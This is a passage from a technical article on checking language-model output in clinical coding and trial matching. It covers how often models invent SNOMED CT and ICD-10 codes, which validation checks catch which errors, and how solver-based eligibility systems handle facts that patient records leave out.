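                                 8    8 7 6 5 9 3 2 1 0 4
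                                 9    9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0
```

The rightmost digit of the pneumonia code, 233604007, is 7. F gives 7 for it, and D(0, 7) is 7. The next digit is 0, at position 1, where F gives 1, and D(7, 1) is 6. The table below continues the calculation and repeats it for 233614007, which differs in one digit.

| Position | Digit of 233604007 | F | Running value | Digit of 233614007 | F | Running value |
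|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | **0** | 9 | 5 | **1** | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | **0** | 2 | 2 | **5** |

The real code ends at 0 and passes. The altered one ends at 5 and fails.

Verhoeff designed his check-digit method to detect errors people make when typing or copying numbers. It catches every change to a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits, but misses about 10% of the errors in which someone adds or omits a digit. If a language model makes up a number and picks the last digit at random, the number has a one in ten chance of passing. For example, 233614003 passes the check. Only a lookup in the ontology can show whether any concept has that number.

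### How often models write codes that don't exist

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured this on 272 hospital discharge summaries, of which 68 formed the test set. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attach SNOMED CT codes to the medical phrases, and looked up each code in the March 2025 US release. They ran each model in four settings:

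- **Phrases supplied:** the model received the phrases to code, with their positions in the text.
- **Phrases found by the model:** the model listed each phrase and which occurrence it meant, with a code.
- **End to end:** the model also had to give the exact character positions of each phrase.
- **Retrieval:** the model listed the phrases, a search found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one.

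The ranges below cover the three models. The F1 score measures both finding the phrases and coding them, so it doesn't apply when the researchers supply the phrases.

| Setting | Share of all output codes that don't exist | Share of distinct codes that don't exist | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | not applicable |
| Phrases found by the model | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 44.1–61.2% |
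| End to end | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 1.8–16.3% |
| Retrieval | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 18.7–22.6% |

These figures come from the paper's results tables, because its text and conclusion give somewhat different ones. The share of distinct codes is higher because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most non-existent codes appeared only once or a few times. The end-to-end F1 scores are very low partly because the models counted characters badly.

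Supplying the phrases did not help the models avoid non-existent codes. One likely reason is that the prompt required a code for every supplied phrase, whereas the end-to-end prompt let the model write a row of zeros if it was uncertain.

Most of these errors are easy to catch because the codes break the identifier's format rules. In the nine combinations of model and setting without retrieval, 96% to 99% of the non-existent codes were malformed in this way, usually because of a wrong check digit. For GPT-5.2 with phrases supplied, 38.2% of distinct codes didn't exist and 36.9% were malformed. The paper's conclusion puts malformed codes at only about a third of the erroneous ones, but its tables don't support that. A random check digit would be right one time in ten, so one might expect more of the non-existent codes to be well-formed. Some made-up codes that passed by chance may have matched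 real concepts and been counted as existing.

A further 3.6% to 4.7% of distinct codes were real but inactive. Few or none of these can have been counted as non-existent, because the gap between the shares of non-existent and malformed codes was at most 1.3 percentage points. The text that models learn from mixes old and new codes, usually without indicating which release they belong to.

The models also mixed codes from different extensions. Depending on the setting, GPT-5.2 drew on five to eight extensions, Sonnet on five to ten and Opus on two to seven. When Opus used only two, one belonged to Britain's National Health Service and the other to Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. In total, the models also used about a dozen unregistered namespaces.

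Abbreviations from blood tests caused the most errors. The phrases most often given non-existent codes included MCV (the size of red blood cells), MCH (how much haemoglobin they contain) and RDW (how much their size varies). GPT-5.2 sometimes replied with a code from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV it once gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and once 33728-7, the LOINC code for tumour size. The test set contained a suitable SNOMED CT concept for at least half of the phrases that caused the most errors, so the models could have given a real code for those.

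Removing every non-existent code would still have left many wrong ones. With the phrases supplied, 52.4% of Opus's real codes matched the test set's concept, compared with 48.1% of Sonnet's and 34.8% of GPT-5.2's. Real but wrong codes were about as likely to be too specific as too general, so nobody could predict whether such errors would include too many patients or too few.

The accuracy scores need more caution than the rates of non-existent codes. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product. They re-annotated the test set with their own engine, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove doubtful annotations. They acknowledge that this favours their product, which scored an F1 of 89.9%, and treat that score as an upper bound. The rates of non-existent codes avoid this problem because they depend on the SNOMED CT release, not the annotations.

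The low F1 scores with retrieval are also weak evidence against searching an ontology, because the team fixed the number of candidates at five and didn't tune the search. The models could only choose a correct code if the search had found it, and matching by name similarity works poorly for abbreviations such as "MCH". Some of the wrong answers were also close to the correct concept. The retrieval setting scored 12% to 15% on the strict measure but 41% to 45%, the best of any setting, on a version that gives partial credit for similar concepts. In a formula, though, a similar but incorrect code may change who is eligible.

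### What each check catches

Once a system has a code, a program can test it in several ways. Each test runs in a fraction of a second, so most of the effort goes into the data and decisions it needs. The table starts with the test that takes the least effort.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and check digit | arithmetic | most made-up numbers, codes from other vocabularies, descriptions used as concepts | well-formed numbers that nobody has assigned |
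| Membership in a pinned release | a copy of one release | every other non-existent code | inactive codes |
| Active status | the status field in the same release | retired codes | active codes that the patient records don't use |
| Edition | knowledge of which edition the records use | codes from another country's or company's extension | codes of the wrong kind |
| Semantic type | each concept's category, and the category that the atom requires | a procedure in place of a disease | the wrong disease |
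| Permitted attribute and value | SNOMED CT's rules for combining concepts | impossible combinations | permitted combinations that the text doesn't support |

"Pinned" means the system names one edition and one release date and uses them throughout. A check against "SNOMED CT" in general is undefined because no single distribution contains all the codes, as HL7 points out. A standard reference format gives the edition and date together.

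The edition check matters when trial criteria and patient records come from different places. If a model codes a criterion with a concept from the British extension, and an American hospital's records don't use that extension, the two will not match even if the hospital uses a concept with the same meaning. A program can flag the possible mismatch by reading the namespace in the concept's identifier. According to SNOMED International's *The Namespace Hierarchy*, every registered namespace has its own concept in the release files, so a program can also detect invented namespaces.

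Checking whether a code is inactive is not enough, because an inactive code may have a replacement. SNOMED CT releases link many retired concepts to their replacements, and a program can follow the link. Some retired concepts were ambiguous and have several possible replacements, so choosing one requires deciding which meaning was intended.

The semantic type check uses the category that SNOMED CT attaches to each concept's full name, such as "disorder" or "procedure". It would have stopped SatIR from coding the target of a cervical cancer trial as a screening procedure. Born and colleagues found that people had made the same mistake in the original test set, coding "infiltrates" in a chest X-ray report as "Infiltration (procedure)" instead of as a lung abnormality.

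A formula can use attributes to describe a concept by combining others. For example, "severe renal impairment" can be written as renal impairment with the attribute "severity" set to "severe". SNOMED CT's rules would reject a severity of "kidney", because a body part is not a permitted value, but they would accept "mild" even when the criterion is "severe renal impairment".

Here is how the checks apply to five codes that a translator might produce:

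| Phrase in the text | Code | Problem | Cheapest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 233614007 | one digit is wrong | check digit |
| MCV | 787-2 | LOINC code | format |
| any condition | 1572871000006117 | identifies a description | format (partition) |
| infiltrates, on an X-ray | 231287002 | a procedure, not a finding | semantic type |
| type 2 diabetes | 46635009 | code for type 1 diabetes | none |

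The code in the last row is active, belongs to the International Edition and identifies a disorder, as the atom requires. If a translator used it in the invented criterion, the formula would look for people with type 1 diabetes and reject the 58-year-old man. A wrong code can pass the checks for ontology validity because they test only the code and its role. Finding the error requires comparing the concept's name with the words in the text.

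A check against a medical terminology can also be too lenient. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to write artificial records of lung cancer patients. Their ontology check accepted any record with at least one recognisable SNOMED CT concept. The check rejected 24 of the 364 records that had already passed a check for missing fields. All 512 records in another batch passed the ontology check, yet 20.1% broke the rules for cancer staging. A record with one real concept and ten invented ones would pass, so "validated against SNOMED CT" can mean very little unless the check covers every code.

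### A real code that the text doesn't support

*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) separates two types of error in ICD-10 coding. A Type I error is a code that doesn't exist in the official codebook. A Type II error is a real code for a condition that the patient doesn't have, such as the code for pulmonary embolism when the note reads "no evidence of pulmonary embolism".

Hybrid-Code v2 has a small language model, BioMistral-7B, propose codes for a hospital note, and adds codes from its own table of phrases. A code must then pass five tests:

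1. The code is in the ICD-10 codebook.
2. The note contains evidence for it.
3. The note doesn't negate it.
4. The condition is present now, not past or future.
5. The code doesn't conflict with ICD-10's rules about which codes exclude each other.

Yu reports no Type I errors (codes that don't exist) on 5,000 hospital notes. GPT-4 without these tests wrote non-existent codes 9% of the time in its most predictable setting and 18% of the time with more random sampling. Yu describes the system as having "zero Type-I hallucination by construction" because the codebook test rejects every code that isn't in the codebook.

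The proof is correct, but it applies to any system that deletes unlisted codes at the end. Some of the experimental results don't fit it. Yu also ran the system with single tests switched off. Type I errors made up 8% of the codes without the negation test, 3% without the exclusion test, and 2% without the test for past and future conditions. The codebook test was still on in all three runs, so all three figures should be zero according to the proof. Either the Type I column counts something other than non-existent codes, or the software did not always apply the codebook test.

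The results for GPT-4 have a similar problem. Yu gives it a precision of 92% and a Type I rate (non-existent codes) of 9%, both as shares of the same set of codes. A non-existent code can't be correct, so the two shares can't add up to more than 100% unless the answer key itself contains non-existent codes. With random sampling they add up to 108%. Yu also converted the answer key from the older ICD-9, and only about a quarter of the mappings are exact. These figures therefore don't show how often GPT-4 invents codes.

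Type II errors are the larger problem. Hybrid-Code v2 had a precision of 88% (92% in the abstract), so about one code in eight was wrong even though all of them existed. Its five tests could also miss an error in the invented note, where the patient's father is on dialysis. The American version of ICD-10 has a code for dependence on dialysis, which could pass every test if it were assigned to the patient, because the note contains the words "on dialysis" in the present tense and without negation.

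### Designs that don't trust the model's code

Since a model's memory for codes is unreliable, a system can avoid asking for them and get the code from the ontology instead.

A lookup program keeps a dictionary of phrases and their codes and searches the note for those phrases. KIRI, the winner of a 2025 SNOMED CT coding competition, works this way. It can't output a non-existent code, and after retraining on Born and colleagues' annotations it reached an F1 of 77.6%, far above the three language models. Its advantage depends on having suitable training notes. *UMCR* (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026) compared several systems on the competition's original annotations. KIRI, designed for that task, scored 0.55, while three general dictionary tools scored between 0.11 and 0.15. Lookup also works poorly on wording that isn't in the dictionary.

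Some systems, such as SatIR, link phrases to medical concepts by searching for candidates and having the language model choose among them. Even with retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced one non-existent code in Born and colleagues' test, because the models had to copy out the code number. A program can prevent this error by having the model return the candidate's position in the list, or by rejecting any code that isn't in the list.

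One risk of choosing a code from a list of candidates is that the list may not contain the right one. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, measured this for short diagnoses in Russian, using only the first three characters of the ICD-10 code. A trained classifier proposed ten codes, and the right one was among them for 93.1% of the 1,511 test phrases. The complete system, which called a language model for about a third of the phrases, chose correctly for 83.2%. The right code was missing from the list for about 7% of the phrases, and the system chose the wrong code from a list that contained the right one for about 10%.

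Letting the model search repeatedly can reduce the first problem. In UMCR, the model can take up to eight actions for each phrase, such as searching for names and exploring related concepts, before it assigns a code or leaves the phrase unlinked. With Qwen3.8-27B as the model, UMCR scored 0.35 on the SNOMED CT notes, against 0.19 for each of two simpler retrieval systems. That's still well below KIRI, but UMCR had no training on those notes. *OntologyAligner* (2026) adds a step after retrieval and selection that uses the ontology's hierarchy to decide between close candidates. It chose the right code for 88.8% of terms for physical traits and symptoms, averaged across test sets. Those terms had already been extracted, so the score leaves out errors made in finding phrases in a note.

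**Discarding the code and matching the name.** Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built artificial patient records from medical exam questions. The language model Kimi 2.5 extracted diagnoses and findings, and suggested codes for them. The pipeline throws away every SNOMED CT code that the model proposes and maps the name in up to four passes, each of which handles only what the previous ones left over:

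1. An exact match with a name or synonym in the September 2025 US edition.
2. For diagnoses, SNOMED CT's official map to ICD-10, read in reverse.
3. An approximate match of the spelling, with a similarity of at least 0.95 for diagnoses and 0.90 for findings.
4. The concept whose name has the closest meaning according to a medical language model, with a similarity of at least 0.70 for diagnoses and 0.65 for findings.

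The pipeline gave a code to 88.0% of 9,623 diagnoses and 97.5% of 36,620 findings. All of these codes exist, but the percentages measure coverage, not accuracy. The last pass can accept a related but different concept. The pipeline also strips the category from each concept's full name before matching, so a finding could match a procedure with the same name unless a later step checks the type.

Park and colleagues treat ICD-10 codes differently, and the model's suggestions can reach the output. They describe each suggested code as only a candidate, but the pipeline accepts it if the official table lists it as billable. That test settled 83.2% of the 53,746 diagnosis mentions without comparing the code's meaning with the diagnosis. Matching by name settled another 4.5%. For 7.3%, nothing matched, and the pipeline kept the model's suggestion but flagged it. The remaining 5.0% received no code.

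The paper's own example shows how a real code can be wrong. A patient has thirst, frequent urination and confusion, and is diagnosed with a hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The pipeline validated the code E11.01, which in the American version of ICD-10 means type 2 diabetes with hyperosmolarity *with coma*. The code for the same condition without coma is E11.00, which is the better match if the patient was only confused. A codebook lookup cannot detect this kind of error, because both codes exist.

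| Design | Can a non-existent code get through? | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | no | unfamiliar wording, ambiguous abbreviations |
| Retrieval, then selection | only if the model copies the code and no program checks it | the right concept isn't on the list, or the model chooses another |
| Synthetic Hospital, SNOMED CT | no | the closest name belongs to a different concept |
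| Synthetic Hospital, ICD-10 | possibly, with a flag | a real code for a different condition |

### Newer models

The three models in Born and colleagues' study have since been replaced, and newer ones may have memorized more codes. The best recent evidence is for ICD-10. Kopanichuk and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol the Russian diagnoses without a list of candidates, and it produced the right three-character code for 81.0% of them. The system that chose from a list scored 83.2%, but with 1,511 phrases the difference could be due to chance. So a strong model working from memory can come close to a system built for the task, at least on the short codes at the top of ICD-10. SNOMED CT is a harder test because its codes are numbers that don't indicate their meaning.

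*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) found that models given only a prompt often wrote invalid ICD codes or did not follow the required output format. Training smaller models on notes paired with their correct codes taught them both the format and which codes hospitals use, and gave the largest improvement in the study.

Looking up every code in one fixed release of the code system removes all the codes a model invents, however often it invents them. The lookup doesn't catch real codes for the wrong concept, so better recall of codes by the model would still reduce those errors.

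## Facts the record does not mention

Patient notes leave out many of the facts that eligibility depends on, so a program may be unable to evaluate even a faithful formula with the right codes. The invented note gives the man's age, diabetes diagnosis and HbA1c, but nothing about his own kidneys. The trial's exclusion has two atoms, severe renal impairment and dialysis, and somebody has to decide what value each one takes when the note does not mention it.

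A closed-world reading treats every statement missing from the record as false, while an open-world reading treats it as unknown. The answer set rules for NICE guidelines use the closed-world reading when they test for absence. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, coding any finding missing from a chest X-ray report as absent. SMT formulas are open-world by default, because a variable without a value can be either true or false. A third approach is a missingness policy, a stated rule for what value a condition takes when the record doesn't mention it.

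### One gap, three readings

A second invented patient meets the age, diabetes and HbA1c conditions. Her note records severe renal impairment but doesn't mention dialysis. Suppose the trial's staff also write a policy for facts that a note doesn't mention. If a note doesn't mention severe renal impairment, they assume the patient doesn't have it, but if it doesn't mention dialysis, they leave the question open.

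| Reading of an unmentioned fact | Man with no kidney facts in his note | Woman with severe renal impairment, dialysis not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| False | eligible | excluded |
| Unknown | undecided | undecided |
| Value set by the policy above | eligible | undecided |

"Undecided" means that the criterion can hold given the facts in the note, and can also fail.

The closed-world reading always gives a firm answer, but either answer here could be wrong. The man may have kidney disease that this doctor didn't write down, and the woman may be on dialysis at another hospital. The open-world reading avoids both mistakes but leaves both cases undecided. The policy gives an answer only where the people who wrote it were willing to make an assumption.

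A closed-world result can also depend on how the trial words a rule. "HbA1c below 9%" as a requirement and "exclude HbA1c of 9% or above" admit the same people when the value is known. If the note has no HbA1c value and the program treats each atom as false, the two versions disagree:

```
HbA1c < 9.0         atom false, so the patient fails
¬(HbA1c ≥ 9.0)      atom false, so the patient passes
```

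An SMT solver avoids this inconsistency because it treats HbA1c as an unknown number, and the two formulas are equivalent for every number.

### How a solver fills a gap

A solver has a different weakness. If a program asks Z3 only whether the woman could be eligible, the relevant lines are:

```
(assert severe_renal_impairment)
(assert (not (and severe_renal_impairment (not on_dialysis))))
(check-sat)                  ; sat
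(get-value (on_dialysis))    ; true
```

Z3 returns "sat" by setting dialysis to true, the only value that makes her eligible, although nobody recorded that she is on dialysis. A program that reports every "sat" as "eligible" would therefore admit her.

A cautious policy can fail for the same reason. Staff might assume severe renal impairment whenever a note doesn't mention the kidneys, to avoid admitting anyone unsafe. If the policy doesn't also give dialysis a value, Z3 sets it to true and still admits the man. The policy would have to set dialysis to false as well, and it would then exclude every patient whose note mentions neither the kidneys nor dialysis.

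### Observed, imputed and unresolved

VERDICT, the Stanford group's solver-based system for deciding eligibility, separates recorded facts from assumed ones. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes how the system assigns each atom in the trial's formula one of three states. An atom is observed if the note determines its value, and the system stores the supporting words. It is imputed if a policy supplies a value that the note doesn't determine, and the system stores the basis for that value. Otherwise it is unresolved and has no value.

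With the staff's policy, the invented note would give:

| Atom | State | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | observed | 58 | "58-year-old man" |
| Type 2 diabetes diagnosed within 5 years | observed | true | "T2DM diagnosed 2023" |
| HbA1c | observed | 8.1% | "HbA1c 65 mmol/mol" |
| Severe renal impairment | imputed | false | policy on unmentioned kidney disease |
| On dialysis | unresolved | none | none |

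The solver treats observed and imputed values as facts and chooses values for the unresolved atoms. If it can satisfy the trial's formula, VERDICT decides "eligible". VERDICT then lists the values the solver chose in a ledger of assumptions, so a reader can see which values came from the note, which from the policy and which from the solver.

Some entries in the ledger matter more than others. VERDICT's developers distinguish three cases, which the invented exclusion can illustrate:

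| Known from the note | Unresolved | Values that satisfy the exclusion | Developers' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| not on dialysis | severe renal impairment | false only | forced |
| nothing | both atoms | three of the four combinations | alternative |
| on dialysis | severe renal impairment | either, with no effect | inert |

A forced entry identifies exactly what staff need to confirm. An inert entry also appears in the ledger but gives them no useful information. When different combinations of facts would lead to the same decision, the ledger shows whichever one the solver found, which might be "severe renal impairment, on dialysis" for a man with healthy kidneys. Another version of the solver could list a different combination.

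For numbers, VERDICT avoids this problem by reporting the requirement, such as "HbA1c below 9%", instead of the arbitrary number that Z3 picked. If it reported the exclusion in the same way, as "no severe renal impairment, or on dialysis", a coordinator would know what to ask.

A decision can depend almost entirely on unresolved facts. In one of VERDICT's test cases, a 65-year-old man with sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a hip replacement is considered for a trial for people with a blood clot in the lung. The note confirmed only that he was old enough and that he was male, so he couldn't be pregnant. VERDICT classified him as eligible and listed 12 items to check, including whether a scan had shown a clot. A matcher that relies on a language model alone classified him as ineligible because the note recorded no such scan. The reference answer, a majority vote of five GPT-5 judges,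 was "eligible".

### Absence as evidence

SatIR handles many missing facts according to how salient, or noteworthy, they are. Zhou and colleagues assume that a doctor would write down any salient fact about a patient. For each trial condition, a language model judges whether a missing fact is salient, and SatIR then treats the condition as false, true or open. Dialysis is a major treatment, so if a note doesn't mention it, the model would probably conclude that the patient isn't on it. A doctor could more easily leave out a mild allergy, so a note that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that the patient has none.

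Probability explains why the rule can work. Let p be the share of similar patients who have a condition, and m the chance that a note mentions the condition when the patient has it. If notes never mention the condition for patients who don't have it, then:

```
P(condition | not mentioned) = p(1 − m) / ( p(1 − m) + 1 − p )
```

Suppose a patient has a condition with probability p, and the record mentions it with probability m if they do. With invented figures of p = 2% and m = 95%, the probability that the patient has the condition when the record doesn't mention it is about 0.1%, so treating it as false is reasonable. With p = 40% and m = 30%, the probability is about 32%, and treating it as false would often be wrong. The value of m also varies between records. If a brief clinic note mentions the 2% condition only half the time, the probability is about 1%, ten times as high as with the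 fuller record.

SatIR also applies salience to missing detail, which is why a note of plain "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis but not one for the ruptured suppurative kind. SatIR's *Handling Missingness with Salience* explains that the system writes this decision into the trial's formula, where people can review it:

```
acute appendicitis   becomes   acute appendicitis ∨ appendicitis
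```

The new condition is logically the same as "appendicitis", so this step broadens the concept. The broader concept suits a requirement, but in an exclusion it would reject too many people.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the defaults for missing facts by deleting all 1,190 of them and repeating the search for 50 invented patients. The set of trials that passed every test grew by 8% to 21%, depending on the type of search. When they limited each patient's list to its original length, the number of suitable trials in the lists fell from 483 to 446 by GPT-5's judgement and from 580 to 539 by the benchmark's official labels, because unsuitable trials displaced suitable ones. Longer lists would have kept the suitable trials, so the main benefit of the defaults is that staff have fewer trials to read.

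The language model's salience judgements can be wrong, and the medical literature has no formal definition of salience to check them against. SatIR missed a trial for major depressive disorder because the patient's record said "depressive disorder" and SatIR didn't allow for a doctor leaving out "major". Six other failures came from judgements about facts that were missing from the record entirely. In one, the trial required widespread metastatic cancer, and SatIR counted the missing diagnosis against the patient, although notes are unlikely to record it in that form. The review looked only at trials that SatIR had missed, so it couldn't show how often a salience judgement wrongly let a patient in.

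Zhou and colleagues also say that the context for these judgements has to be chosen for each deployment. A kidney specialist's letter that doesn't mention dialysis is strong evidence that the patient isn't on it, while the same omission from a dermatologist's note is much weaker evidence.

### How much depends on the policy

VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark's official answers on 59 of 363 patient–trial pairs. Its developers traced 31 of these disagreements to facts missing from the patient record and ten to errors in translating the trial. The 31 aren't necessarily mistakes, because the benchmark doesn't state how to treat an unmentioned fact, and VERDICT treated the missing facts differently from the benchmark's assessors.

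Clinicians also disagree about how to treat missing facts. One trial in SatIR's evaluation accepted only former smokers, and a patient's note indicated heavy smoking but did not make clear whether he had stopped. GPT-5, used as the judge, labeled him ineligible. One clinician agreed, and another objected that the model had assumed he still smoked.

A clinician on the VERDICT team, instructed to treat unmentioned facts as not established, reviewed 32 pairs from a sample weighted towards cases where systems disagreed. The clinician's verdict differed from the reference answer on 15 pairs. After reading the reference judges' reasoning, the clinician marked ten of the 15 as ambiguous, changed four verdicts and kept one. In one comment, the clinician called a missing fact "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit".

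### Sparse records and staff time

A strict policy rejects a patient whenever the note doesn't confirm a requirement. VERDICT's developers argue that this systematically disadvantages people with sparse records. They note that the amount of documentation varies with continuity of care, language, insurance status and a clinic's resources. A system could be accurate for every well-documented patient and still send fewer people from poorly funded clinics to trials.

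Small differences in documentation add up across criteria. Suppose two patients meet all five of a trial's requirements, but one patient's record has a 95% chance of mentioning each relevant fact and the other's has an 80% chance. If the omissions are independent, a strict policy passes the first patient 77% of the time (0.95^5) and the second 33% of the time (0.8^5).

Treating unmentioned facts as false can also let patients into trials that should exclude them. A patient with a sparse record is more likely to have an unrecorded kidney disease, and so is more likely to be admitted to a trial that could be harmful.

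Leaving unrecorded facts unresolved avoids rejecting patients because of gaps in their records. VERDICT's developers recommend this when missing a suitable patient is worse than letting an unsuitable one through, because staff never review the patients the system doesn't show them. An unsuitable patient who gets through takes up screening time, but the developers expect the trial site's own review to catch the mistake. Staff also have more to check. For the man with the suspected clot, they would have to check 12 items before knowing whether he belonged in the trial.

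Neither system's tests show how often hospital records omit the facts that trials need, because both teams used short, invented notes. The notes in VERDICT's second test were about twice as long as those in its first, and its developers report that more criteria could be settled without the policy. Real records are longer, but they can be repetitive and contradictory. VERDICT's developers could not measure differences between patient groups, because invented notes have no reliable information about demographics or the quality of documentation.

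Writing a policy down lets people examine it, but a language model may not follow it. VERDICT's developers gave GPT-5 their policy in increasingly explicit forms and counted how often its decisions matched the policy. They did this with both their own prompt and ZSPM, an existing method that judges each criterion and then combines the results.

| What GPT-5 received | Developers' prompt | ZSPM |
|---|---|---|
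| Note and trial only | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Verified facts added, with gaps marked | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Policy already applied to each missing fact | 71.4% | 81.1% |

Adding the policy to the developers' prompt slightly lowered agreement. Even when GPT-5 received the result of applying the policy to each fact, it got about one decision in five wrong with ZSPM and more than one in four wrong with the other prompt. VERDICT always follows the policy by design, because the solver computes the decision from the values it receives. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. The test measured only whether decisions followed the policy, so a solver that perfectly applied an unfair policy would get the highest score.

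## Checks by fixed rules and by solver queries

A program can detect some translation errors without understanding the text. For example, the formula may lack a number that the criterion contains, or two of its rules may contradict each other. The checks that need the least computation examine only the formula. Others compare it with the words of the source, and solver queries test what it implies. A formula can pass all these checks and still be unfaithful to the source.

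### Syntax and types

Whenever Z3 loads a formula, it checks grammar and types and rejects undeclared variables. If a translator declares `hba1c_below_9` as true/false and then writes `(< hba1c_below_9 9.0)`, Z3 reports an error.

Z3 does not detect when a translator declares two variables for the same fact. If the criterion uses `on_dialysis` and the patient's facts use `receives_dialysis`, both parse, and the solver can give `on_dialysis` any value that satisfies the criterion. A fixed list of variables prevents this. VERIMED (Hall and Eiers, *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, 2026) translates safety requirements for medical devices into SMT formulas and gives the language model the same 85 typed variables in every prompt. If Z3 rejects the result, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The 85 variables are enough for one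 device, but the criteria of thousands of trials would need a longer list.

When SatIR tests a new fragment of code, Z3 loads it together with the earlier fragments and checks for syntax errors, type errors and immediate contradictions. If Z3 finds a problem, the language model rewrites the fragment using the error message. A second language-model step checks the fragments that pass for reversed negations, missing qualifiers and duplicated content. If a requirement keeps failing, SatIR can weaken or skip it, and records that it did so. Skipping a requirement can only increase the number of patients who qualify.

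After GPT-5 repairs a program, Zhou and colleagues run another fixed check on its brackets, permitted types and the written definition that must accompany each variable. If the repaired program fails, SatIR keeps the previous version. But the program for the bacterium study still required every volunteer to have hepatitis B.

Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, prevent most syntax errors by having fixed code, not the language model, write the formula. The model identifies only the outermost structure of a sentence, such as "not" or "and", and rewrites the parts as shorter sentences. It then treats each part in the same way until only atoms remain. For the invented exclusion, the result should be this tree:

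```
not
└─ and
   ├─ severe renal impairment
   └─ not
      └─ on dialysis
```

The code goes through the tree twice, first to declare every name and then to write the formula. The team tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 66% to 99% of the sentences had correct syntax, compared with 1% to 81% for a method that restricts the model's output to a grammar.

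The answers were much less accurate. Each problem asks whether a conclusion follows, is contradicted or remains uncertain, so guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three answers were equally common. NL2Logic scored 26% to 40% on FOLIO and 33% to 41% on LogicNLI, a similar test. With the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, it raised the rate of correct syntax on FOLIO from 81% to 99%, but its accuracy was 40%, compared with 61% for the grammar method.

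Words with a built-in negation caused some of the errors. Given "John is unable to walk", the parser sometimes rewrote the sentence as "John is not unable to walk" and then got stuck in a loop. The paper has a similar error in a worked example, where the sentence describes Rina as either a student who doesn't know that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who does, but the printed formula makes her a student who knows or a non-student who doesn't. Eligibility criteria use many such words, including "unable", "intolerant" and "inadequate".

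### Ranges, units and forced abstention

A range check on HbA1c, with limits of 3% and 20%, would catch a misplaced decimal point that turns 8.1 into 81, as well as a value of 65 mmol/mol that was not converted to a percentage. It would accept a threshold of 7.0 that should have been 9.0. SatIR's variable names include the unit, so a program can also compare that unit with the one in the text.

The database assistant that Dehkalani and colleagues built, CLEAR-Med, combines such checks with a rule for refusing to answer. One language model writes an SQL query, runs it and drafts an answer. Fixed rules then check that:

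- the query only reads the database
- the system has kept the query and its result
- the query selects the right patients and columns
- no denominator is missing
- the arithmetic, units and ranges are correct

If those checks pass, a language model from a different company reviews the answer and can accept it, request a repair or abstain. CLEAR-Med allows one repair, which means writing and running a new query. It abstains after a second failure or if the reviewing model is unavailable.

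Dehkalani and colleagues prove a guarantee for this design. Let P₁ to Pₖ be the properties that the fixed rules check. If each rule passes only when its property really holds, and the database runs queries correctly, then:

```
CLEAR-Med gives an answer  →  P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₖ
```

The guarantee covers only properties that someone has written as a rule. If a hospital asked how many of its patients meet the invented criterion, the rule about selecting the right patients could stop a query that omits "age ≤ 65" only if the constraints written for that question included the upper limit. A system that always abstained would also satisfy the guarantee, so the share of questions a system answers matters.

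The team hasn't yet measured that share. They tested only the first language model, on 25 questions about 532 newborns, each asked five times. It answered 83 of 125 correctly, compared with 15 for ChatGPT without the database. The test doesn't show how many of the 42 wrong answers the checks would have stopped.

### Quoted words

A source-span check requires every atom to come with a quotation from the text, and a program searches the text for that quotation, usually by exact match ignoring capitalization and spacing. The check catches invented quotations. It also makes invented conditions easier to spot, such as "taking metformin", which no words in the example criterion support.

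A genuine quotation may not support the whole statement. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines, with a quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave word-for-word quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but a language model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partly supported nearly all the others. When the team searched the same guideline sections for further quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the inadequate quotations were too short rather than irrelevant. In the invented criterion, the words "type 2 diabetes" only partly support the atom about a diagnosis within five years because they omit the time limit.

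Zhang and colleagues also accept quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Unless the matching rule limits what the ellipsis can skip, it would accept "exclude … on dialysis" as a quotation from the invented criterion, even though the quotation reverses the exception.

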